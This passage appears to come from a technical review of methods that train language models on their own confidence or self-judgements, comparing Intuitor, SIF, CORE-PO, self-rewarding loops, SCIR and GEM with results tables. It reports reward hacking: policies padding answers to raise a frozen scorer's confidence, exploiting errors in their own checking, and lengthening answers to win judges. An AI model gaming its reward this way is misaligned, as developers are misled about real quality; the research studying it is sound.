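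Intuitor was slightly worse than the other two methods at maths but better at code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it generalizes better because it rewards the whole chain, and they observed the trained model reasoning in words before writing code. Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the requested form. On one coding problem in the paper, the starting model only repeated the placeholder from the prompt. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote gibberish at first and went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, and most of that gain must have come from learning the form.

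Intuitor also raised maths accuracy in other model families. On MATH, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct improved from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% when trained with answer labels. OLMo 2 7B improved from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4%. The gains in code did not carry over to OLMo, whose CRUXEval score fell from 23.8% to 21.5%, about as much as with answer labels. OLMo's training data are public, so outsiders can check them for leaked test questions. Random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in the same set-up, so not just any reward would have produced Intuitor's gains on that model.

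Intuitor uses no preference or answer labels during training, but it depends on what the model has already learned. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on the 3B Llama without instruction tuning, accuracy stayed near zero. The instruction-tuned version did improve, but it had already been through alignment. The method also needs a scorer that changes with the policy. When a frozen copy of the starting model gave the scores, the policy began padding its answers, which raised the scores, and accuracy collapsed.

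If answer labels are available, training on confidence may work best as a first stage, before training on the labels. One pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO with answer labels gave 67.2% on MATH500, while two passes of GRPO with answer labels gave 64.4%. Averaging the advantages from the two methods gave 63.2%, slightly worse than one pass with answer labels alone.

### Requiring more than a high average

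Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 58 steps. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train Qwen3-1.7B for 115 steps, with much worse results. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero.

A model's average confidence over a chain may hide differences within the chain. A few hundred very predictable tokens can raise the average even if the model remains unsure at the points that decide the answer. Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), a method published in October 2026, therefore rewards a chain only if the model is more confident in it than in its rivals at most levels of certainty.

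1. The model writes eight candidates for a question. The program sets aside any with fewer than 550 tokens.
2. For each remaining chain, it sorts the tokens from highest to lowest self-certainty. It then takes ten groups of 100 tokens, spaced evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and averages each group.
3. It compares every pair of chains. One chain beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten groups.
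4. A chain earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 if it does not. When all eight are long enough, it has to beat six of the other seven.
5. GRPO updates the policy on these rewards, skipping questions where every chain received the same one.

The method uses confidence as both a reward and a filter. Unlike Intuitor, it does not have to choose a winner. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on MATH and tested them on 12 sets of maths and science questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

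| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| TTRL | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF, end of training | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO with answer labels | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The results for every method except SIF come from the saved version that did best on validation questions, and choosing that version requires answer labels. SIF's results come from the end of training, so the comparison favours the other methods. SIF still beat training with answer labels on both Qwen models, but on Llama it did worse than both training with answer labels and majority voting. Qwen models have responded unusually well to weak rewards in other work, so the Llama result is probably a better indication of how SIF would perform on other models.

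Simpler changes did not prevent the collapse. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most confident chains in each group raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 75.89%, but it fell to 6.14% by the end. Randomly discarding 40% of the chains while keeping Intuitor's reward left a final accuracy of 15.14%. The researchers ran each of these tests only once. Late in training, 73.3% of the chains that SIF's filter kept were correct, compared with 71.1% of all the chains sampled. This difference is small, so the filter alone probably doesn't explain the stability.

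The minimum length may exclude correct answers outside competition maths. A correct answer to the paracetamol question takes a few lines, so SIF would never train on it. Developers could lower the limit, but Lu and colleagues report no tests with short answers.

### Scoring the reasoning and its steps

A vote can reward bad reasoning, as in the Albany example. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, show how such an error could spread to other questions. In their example, a chain correctly says that some water is frozen and chooses 0°C, but also calls 32°C a boiling point. If training rewards the chain, the model might later repeat that water boils at 32°C. They also had OpenAI's o4-mini judge the reasoning in chains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It found errors in many chains with popular answers, even when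 the answer was right.

Their method, CORE-PO, asks the model whether each chain's reasoning is correct and whether the answer is correct given that reasoning. It then multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to "true" in each case. A chain with 0.5 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer scores 0.45, below the 0.64 for a chain with 0.8 on both. The model writes five candidate chains per question, and DPO trains it to prefer those with higher scores. The preference pairs come from the current policy throughout training rather than from a fixed data set.

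The table shows accuracy in percent when each model writes a single answer by greedy decoding. The MATH column covers only the hardest questions.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.2 | 84.5 | 32.4 | 22.6 |
| after ScPO | 85.7 | 86.0 | 33.7 | 25.1 |
| after CORE-PO | 86.8 | 87.5 | 35.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 90.0 | 89.1 | 30.6 | 45.4 |
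| after ScPO | 91.0 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 49.6 |
| after CORE-PO | 91.3 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 49.6 |

CORE-PO's lead over ScPO is clearest on the two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, where lucky answers are most likely. It gained nothing over ScPO on MATH. Before training, the Llama model could already reach 89.6% on GSM8K and 25.6% on MATH by voting over eight samples, so training did not beat voting on either set. CORE-PO needs no labels for its training questions, but both starting models were already aligned.

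*Genius* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores individual steps instead of finished chains. A step can look plausible without helping to solve the problem, so the method has the model continue the chain before scoring the step. At each of four points, it keeps two unfinished chains and has the model write four possible next steps for each. The model then completes all eight resulting chains. A step's score is the average log-probability of the text that follows it, so steps score higher when the model continues from them confidently.

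The program picks two of the eight steps to continue from at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely to be picked. It also makes a training pair from the highest-scoring complete chain and another drawn from the rest. The 25,000 unlabelled queries in the main experiment yielded 100,000 pairs.

Scores based on so few simulations contain a lot of noise, so Genius changes the DPO loss to reduce the effect of doubtful pairs. It calculates how much each chain's score improved on that of the previous step. If the rejected chain improved more than the preferred one, training multiplies the rejected chain's term in the loss by

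w = e^(−(rejected gain − preferred gain)/α)

where α is a constant. If the difference is 0.5 and α is 1, w is 0.61, and the rejected chain receives a smaller penalty. When the preferred chain improved more, w is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Genius raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across seven reasoning benchmarks from 49.65% to 57.08%. ScPO reached 52.12% with the same queries, perhaps because general queries often have no short answer to vote on. The starting scores seem low, though. Xu and colleagues measured 70.28% on GSM8K before training and 78.32% after, while Jang and colleagues measured 84.2% for the same model with no training. Prompts and settings can easily produce such differences, so a better prompt might have produced some of Genius's gain without training. Genius still beat the other training methods tested under the same conditions.

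### When confidence tracks correctness

He et al. conclude that confidence rewards work when the starting model's confidence matches correctness, and fail badly when it does not. Researchers test this match in two ways. One is calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The other is whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

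A developer who wants a confidence cutoff of 0.9 to mean 90% accuracy needs a well-calibrated model. But for a reward, only the comparison between candidates matters, so a model that is equally overconfident on every answer could still provide a useful reward.

Alignment training tends to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Tuning made the models more accurate but raised their calibration error by 13.1 percentage points on average. Using the normal chat format added another 2.7 points. Together, the two changes raised the error from 0.07 to 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

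Instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of preferences. Xie and colleagues came closer by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways and measuring their confidence on seven tasks, including common-sense questions, trivia and maths.

| | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.806 | 0.163 |
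| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Fine-tuning on correct answers trains the model to match how often each answer occurs in the data, which favours calibrated probabilities. GRPO keeps raising the probability of any candidate that beats its group's average, even slightly, until that probability approaches 1. DPO rewards increasing the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, whatever the actual probabilities. In this experiment, calibration error fell after both GRPO and DPO, but Xie and colleagues attribute that to higher accuracy, since confidence remained close to 0 or 1. The starting model had also been trained with reinforcement learning beforehand.

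Developers who choose a pretrained model usually get more reliable probabilities, but the model may not follow the prompt, as Intuitor's failure on the untuned Llama shows. An aligned model can follow the prompt, but alignment has already removed some of the information in its confidence.

Models are also more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers both as the model's reply and as part of the user's message. The models gave "true" a probability 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. This bias could distort a filter that uses CORE-PO's type of score. It would do less harm to a ranking of the model's own chains, since it raises all their scores. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without further training.

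The AUROC figures are also hard to apply to rewards because they compare answers to different questions. A model can score well by being confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones, which is useful for deciding which questions to keep. But GRPO and DPO compare several answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't help. A high AUROC across an exam therefore does not establish that confidence can pick the best of eight candidate answers to one question.

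On medical questions, AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901 in the tests that included JEV and Solar Decide. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but a calibration error of 0.331. Its probabilities could help rank questions for an expert to check, but a cutoff of 0.9 would not mean accuracy near 90%.

Confidence may be a weaker signal of correctness in languages other than English. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) used the gap between the top two options as its confidence score. A Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.734 in English and 0.646 in Arabic. The two sets had different questions, so language may not be the only reason for the difference. Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, scored only 0.600 in English and 0.579 in Arabic. An AUROC of 0.6 means that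 a wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a right one in about four of every ten comparisons. Using the highest option probability instead of the gap made almost no difference.

These medical tests are mostly multiple choice, so the program can read the model's confidence directly from the probabilities of the options. A letter advising a tenant has no such list of options. The model's average confidence across the letter would depend heavily on standard legal phrases, which are easy to predict, and a letter that left out the filing deadline might well score higher than one that included it. To check whether this happens, a developer would need to have lawyers assess a sample of letters, then compare their assessments with the scores.

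## Asking the model to judge its own chains in writing

A model can reread a letter it wrote to a tenant and report whether it mentions the filing deadline, which a confidence score does not reveal. Written judgements like this work on any kind of answer, and the developer can specify what the model should look for. But the model has to reason correctly a second time, and it may overlook the missing deadline for the same reason it left it out.

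### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a complete training procedure on written judgements. They started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B and used Open Assistant, a public collection of answers written and ranked by people.

1. The model learned to answer from 3,200 human-written examples and to judge from 1,630 example evaluations. Another copy of the model had written the evaluations, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.
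2. The trained model wrote four candidates for each new prompt.
3. The same model gave each candidate a score out of five. It did this three times, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a better/worse pair. The program dropped the prompt if their scores were equal.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the updated model began the next round.

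The judging prompt has the model add one point each for relevance, coverage of most of the question, a useful basic answer, a clear and well-organized answer, and expert quality without padding. The model writes a short justification before it gives the total.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The win rate below is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

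| | After seed training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The third row attracted interest because the model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging. However, a version not trained on the 1,630 evaluations ranked 65.1% of pairs correctly. Training on those evaluations, which had been filtered using people's rankings, therefore added 13.6 points, while two rounds of self-training added 3.

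Accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell, and on another test the score for maths, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Open Assistant prompts contained too few reasoning tasks. They also acknowledge that longer answers may explain some of the higher win rate.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the same loop on the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which statistically adjusts for the difference in length, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%. Almost all of the apparent improvement therefore came from longer answers.

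Despite its name, the original loop relied on two other models as well as human answers and rankings. Llama 2-Chat, which was already aligned, wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model to decide when each round should stop.

### Judging the judgements

DPO in this loop trains the model to write better answers, but not directly to judge them. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added direct training in judging and a rule to stop answers from getting longer.

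Their model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and eleven judgements of each answer. The length rule treats answers with similar average scores as equally good. If the averages run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is a fifth of that range, answers scoring 4.6 or more count as good and answers scoring 3.4 or less count as poor. The program pairs the shortest good answer with the longest poor one.

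To train the judge, the program picks the answer whose eleven scores vary most. It shows the model two judgements of that answer at a time and asks which one applies the criteria more accurately, then repeats the question with the order swapped. It uses the results to rate each judgement, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-rated judgement to the lowest-rated one.

After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while answers became only about 100 characters longer. Self-rewarding with the length rule but without judge training reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on judging the judgements. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult user questions, the full method scored 29.1% and the version without judge training scored 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

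It is also unclear how much the judge improved. After the second round, the version with judge training agreed with GPT-4 on 61.6% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the version without it. By the fourth round, both versions agreed with GPT-4 on about 64.5%.

The extra training also introduced biases. When comparing two judgements, the model picked the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. When the scores were equal, it picked whichever judgement came first 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second. The average score it gave to answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from adequate ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

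*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this and related methods, and lists shared bias, sensitivity to prompts and cost as unsolved problems. Shared bias matters most when the same model writes the answers, judges them and then checks those judgments. If it has learned that an outdated treatment is correct, it will recommend that treatment and approve it at both later stages. Meta-rewarding still depends on earlier human supervision, since it started from an aligned model and used the Open Assistant judging data.

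### Judging one step at a time

A single score for a long maths solution gives the model little information about where it went wrong, and the score itself may be unreliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o. When it scored whole solutions, its agreement with people was 0.32. When it chose the better of two possible next steps, its agreement was 0.88. (This is a different group from the one behind EMPO.)

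Their method therefore has the model judge individual steps. The model writes six possible next steps and compares every pair. The step with the most wins becomes part of the solution, and DPO trains the model to prefer it to the step with the fewest wins. If all six have the same number of wins, the program goes back one step and tries again.

The table gives average accuracy in percent across six sets of maths problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. "Start" means after seed training, and "end" means after three rounds of self-judging.

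| | 7B, start | 7B, end | 72B, start | 72B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| Comparing steps | 51.3 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 60.6 |

Two small competition sets have a large effect on these averages. The 72B model gained 10 points on AIME and 12.5 on AMC, or about three and five more correct answers. It gained an average of 1.3 points on the other four sets. The result suggests that comparing steps can avoid the decline seen with whole-solution scores, but it is weak evidence of a large improvement in mathematics.

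Most of the judging ability came from outside the model. A process reward model trained on PRM800K, a human-annotated set of maths steps, helped select the seed comparisons, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations. This seed training raised the 72B model's accuracy on similar comparisons from 73.4% to 95.6%, and three rounds of self-judging did not change it. A developer in medicine or law would need a comparable teacher model, or experts to annotate steps.

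### Checking a verdict against the model's probabilities

A model trained with DPO can rank two answers without writing a verdict. The DPO formula contains an implicit reward for each answer, based on how far training has raised the answer's probability above the reference model's, and the program can compare these rewards. If training has made letter A more probable and letter B less probable, the implicit reward favours A. If the model then writes that B is better, at least one of the two rankings is wrong.

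Zhou and colleagues found that during ordinary self-rewarding, the written and implicit rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as they would by chance. The rate was 48 to 50% even on pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on.

Their method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), uses a pair for DPO only when both rankings agree. A second term in the loss pushes the two rankings towards agreement. To reduce the effect of wording and order, the written ranking averages over four versions of the question, made from two prompts, each with the answers in both orders. SCIR reads the probability of each choice, so the model does not have to write a full evaluation.

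With Mistral-7B, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds. Training on rankings from a separate reward model raised it to 15.9%. In the last round, removing either the agreement filter or the extra loss term still left about two-thirds of that round's gain, so neither part alone explains the improvement. SCIR used no new preference labels, but the starting model had learned from human-written answers and 2,000 examples of judging. The agreement filter cannot detect an error that affects both rankings.

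A simpler fault in five-point scoring is that many answers receive the same score. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) address this in *IPO* with implicit preference optimization, which asks the model whether an answer is suitable and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Xie and colleagues used the same kind of confidence score. In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and a version with one wrong starting value scored 0.35.

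Garg and colleagues tested both approaches on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| | Five-point score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 31.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 49.8 | 77.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.4 | 78.1 |

The five-point scores fall below the 50% expected from random guessing because a tie does not count as a correct ranking. The new scores still varied widely by subject. On maths pairs, Llama 3 8B reached only 55.0% while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached 98.2%, so a developer can't assume that the larger model is the better judge.

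Garg and colleagues then used the scores to build DPO pairs for Mistral 7B Instruct. Its average over five tests rose from 53.5% to 54.4%. It fell to 48.0% with five-point scoring and to 53.1% with a separate reward model. They ran each experiment once, so the small gain may be noise, but the advantage over five-point scoring is larger. The method needs no new preference labels, although Mistral was already aligned and a separate classifier sorted the prompts by subject.

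### Rules in place of labels

The judging prompt in the self-rewarding loop is a rubric, a short written list of criteria for scoring an answer. People can put their knowledge into a rubric instead of comparing thousands of answers. Constitutional AI did this with general principles about harmlessness, while other rubrics are specific to one question.

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for the letter to the tenant. It gives three points for the correct filing deadline, two for explaining how to file a response, and one for saying what happens if the tenant does nothing. A letter that covers the first two items scores 5/6, and one that covers the last two scores 3/6. The model can apply the rubric to eight candidate letters, and GRPO can use the scores as rewards.

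But the model may not know the correct deadline. If the rubric only asks for "the correct deadline", the model may award three points for a wrong date. If the lawyer writes the date into the rubric, that item becomes an answer label. So rubrics can remove the need for preference labels while still relying on expert supervision. General principles take less work than a rubric for every question because people write them once, but they leave more for the model to interpret.

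The prompt's wording can also matter as much as the choice of model. Yuan and colleagues tried another five-point prompt that described the scores as levels of quality instead of adding points. Their model agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs with that prompt, compared with 65.1% with the additive version. Garg and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B prompts meant for the wrong subject, such as a chat prompt for a maths question. Its average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%, and its maths accuracy from 56.2% to 21.5%. A developer needs some labelled examples to find out that a prompt is lowering accuracy.

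### When checking is easier than producing

Self-judging is most likely to work when a model can check an answer that it would struggle to find. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, one solution is 4 × 25 − 6. There are 192 ways to order three numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, and 7,680 with four numbers. Checking one takes only two or three calculations.

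He et al. trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model wrote an expression, then was prompted again to judge whether it was correct, and this verdict became the reward. Both models solved more validation problems with this reward than with one for low entropy.

He and colleagues also tracked reward accuracy, which is how often the model's verdict was right. It dropped at around step 200, which they attribute to the policy exploiting errors in its own checking. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of problems the model actually solved kept rising. The recovery is encouraging because confidence and agreement rewards in the same work eventually led to falling accuracy, but the result comes from one task with very simple checks.

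The result also depended on the prompt and on earlier training. The pretrained 1.7B model learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and ending above 80%. It started with higher accuracy than the pretrained model ever reached by the end of training. The reward used no answer labels, but the instruction-tuned model's more reliable learning depended on previous alignment.

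He and colleagues group this method with external rewards, such as running a program against tests or having the proof checker Lean verify a proof. But Lean applies the same rules throughout training, whereas a model checking its own arithmetic changes with every update. On Countdown, a calculator could check the arithmetic exactly.

Laboratories have also used self-checking on harder problems. He and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the results of self-verification as rewards in reinforcement learning. They note that its implementation differs from theirs.

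Checking an answer helps less when it takes the same knowledge as producing one. A model that does not know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding will probably approve an answer that recommends the combination. To notice an omission, the judge also has to know what the answer should have included. A model with access to a legal database can easily check a citation, but a model working from memory may confirm a case that it invented.

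Experiments with checkable answers support this concern. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions and then judge pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Models that solved more of the problems were generally better judges, with correlations of 0.80 in maths, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. A model is therefore likely to be a weaker judge in the subjects where it performs poorly and most needs help.

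The same relationship probably makes self-judging less reliable in languages with little training data. A model that answers poorly in a language may also miss errors in it, or mistake fluent text for correct text. The medical tests in Arabic and English are consistent with this, but they measured confidence on different questions. A judge that works well in English therefore needs a separate test in each language, using answers checked by a competent speaker. Asking it to judge an English translation may help with reasoning, but the translation can hide errors in the original wording.

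### Whether models favour their own answers

Many studies report that models rate their own answers above those of other models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in one medical test ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by using questions with known answers. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths solution to another model's and only one was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on factual questions.

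Both results can be true because strong models make fewer errors. Suppose a model's answer is right in 90 of 100 such pairs. It chooses its own answer in 88 of those 90 and in nine of the other ten. About 91% of the times it chooses its own answer, it is right to do so, yet it recognizes only one of its ten mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that writing longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

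Even the 86% figure may overstate the model's preference for its own work. When a question is hard enough that the model answers it wrongly, the model may also misjudge wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

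Open-ended answers need another way to control for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of the same answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers that other models rate as equally good. The ratings cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation, but any bias the rating models share will affect the result.

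Studies disagree about whether hiding who wrote an answer reduces a judge's bias towards its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured their own answers without knowing who had written them, and revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in blind judging, and a slight tendency in the opposite direction. But judges gave higher scores to items labelled as their own and lower scores to items labelled as another's, whatever the true source. The two studies may differ because these judges rated selections instead of generated text, so writing style could not reveal the author. Together, the results suggest that style and labels can each bias a judge.

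Giving the judge detailed criteria does not remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this bias with a ratio, where values above 1 indicate self-preference. On a programming test, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge recognized as its own. One suggested cause is that models favour text they find easy to predict, but among the most predictable answers the ratio was still 1.48 on the programming test and only 1.03 on a health test. On both tests, self-preference increased with answer length.

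Having another model from the same family do the judging may not help much. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour related models and models that behave like them.

Like overconfidence, a model's general preference for its own work does little harm when the model only ranks its own candidates. The 86% figure is still a concern because a model with a mistaken belief may choose a candidate that repeats the mistake over one that happens to be right, and DPO will then train it to repeat the mistake more often. The general preference matters more when a developer has the model compare its answers with experts' answers, or uses its scores to decide whether training has worked.

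## GEM: a complete training procedure for a few thousand labels

A developer with a few thousand preference labels can combine ordinary preference training with self-judging. GEM, short for generative entropy-guided preference modeling, uses the labels in a brief first stage and then has the model score its own reasoning chains by their entropy. Zhao and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (not the group behind Intuitor) designed it for fields such as medicine and law and presented it in January 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference.

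### How GEM scores a chain

1. The model learns to imitate the preferred answer in each labelled pair. This stage takes a few passes over the data and makes no use of the rejected answers.
2. The model writes up to five candidates for each question, with enough randomness to keep them varied.
3. A program scores each candidate by its entropy and ranks the group. It may drop candidates with very low scores.
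4. An update called SEGA (self-evaluated group advantage) raises the probability of candidates that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

The score is

S = −H(final) + λ × H(fork)

H(final) is the entropy at the final answer, and H(fork) is the average entropy of the m most uncertain tokens in the chain. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

GEM penalizes uncertainty only at the end of the reasoning, whereas most of the confidence rewards described earlier penalize it throughout. Zhao and colleagues cite research finding that the success of reasoning depends largely on a few high-entropy tokens, where the model could continue in several ways. High entropy at these points may mean that the model considered alternatives, and certainty throughout may mean that it jumped to a conclusion. The researchers also expect the model to be confident once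 it has reasoned its way to a correct answer.

Suppose the model answers the earlier paracetamol question three times. The correct dose is 270 mg, and λ is 0.5.

| Chain | H(final) | H(fork) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: considers several methods, firmly concludes 27 mg | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | +0.33 |
| B: multiplies straight away, firmly concludes 270 mg | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
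| C: considers several methods, hesitantly concludes 270 mg | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.27 |

Chain A's score is −0.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.5. The group's average is 0.17, so A is the only chain above it. Training makes A more likely and the two correct chains less likely. The score doesn't reflect A's error because none of its terms depends on the correct dose. A majority vote would have chosen 270 mg.

The ranking also depends on λ. Chain B ranks first when λ is below 0.1, but chain C ranks above chain B when λ exceeds 0.67, even though the model was unsure of C's answer. Zhao and colleagues do not report the values they used for λ or m, so it is hard to tell how strongly their experiments rewarded hesitation.

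If m is a fixed number, the score probably favours long chains too. A longer chain has more tokens from which to pick the m most uncertain, so their average uncertainty tends to rise even if the reasoning is no better.

When the answer is a dose, the program can identify the few tokens that state it. It is less clear how the score would work on a letter to a tenant, which may end in a standard closing phrase whose low entropy doesn't indicate whether the advice is right.

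### The SEGA update

Like GRPO, SEGA subtracts the group's average from each reward, but it does not have to divide by the standard deviation. In the example, GRPO's division would turn the advantages into +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. Without the division, a group of nearly equal scores barely changes the policy, whereas Intuitor can make a full-sized update from a trivial difference.

The loss is

loss = −Σ A ln π(candidate)

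where A is the candidate's advantage. Zhao and colleagues also allow a version that keeps only the sign of each advantage. Chain B, which is barely below average, would then receive as large a push downwards as chain C.

SEGA needs no value model and has no penalty for moving away from a reference model. This saves memory but removes a limit on how far training can move the model. On a fixed set of chains, the loss keeps falling as the probability of a below-average chain approaches zero, so the developer has to decide when to stop training. In the GEM experiments, the number of training steps was chosen by checking accuracy on labelled validation data.

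### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs from Skywork Reward Preference, a public data set. They then asked the model to choose the better answer in each pair from three benchmarks. UltraFeedback covers general helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and RewardBench combines several kinds of preference. The figures are the percentage of pairs on which the model's choice matched the benchmark's label.

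| | Average | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 75.7 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| IPO | 68.6 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 68.1 |
| PRO | 66.8 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 66.1 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Reward model and PPO | 60.0 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Imitating preferred answers | 58.6 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

PRO extends DPO from pairs to ranked lists. IPO, by Garg and colleagues, uses the model's probability of "yes" as the score. GEM's lead over IPO suggests that GEM's gains come from more than letting the model judge itself.

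GEM trains the model to answer questions, but this test measures how well it compares existing answers. In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, two rounds of training on answers improved the model's judging by only 3 points. GEM's 17-point gain over imitation is much larger, and the experiments do not show why learning to answer questions improves judging so much.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the quality of the model's own answers. GSM8K accuracy was 40.1% after imitation, 50.2% after DPO and 55.6% after GEM. On MATH, the figures were 5.8%, 8.5% and 10.5%, and on TruthfulQA they were 32.4%, 35.6% and 38.2%.

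On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, GPT-4 Turbo chose GEM's answers over those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points. GEM's tendency to favor long chains could also have raised its win rate, since the paper reports no adjustment for length.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The medical column shows agreement with preferences on a set of medical questions.

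| | UltraFeedback | GSM8K | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither entropy scoring nor SEGA | 69.0 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| SEGA without the final-answer term | 74.2 | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| SEGA without the fork term | 73.8 | 52.7 | 75.0 |
| Full entropy score with DPO | 74.5 | 53.4 | 73.0 |
| Full GEM | 77.1 | 55.6 | 78.2 |

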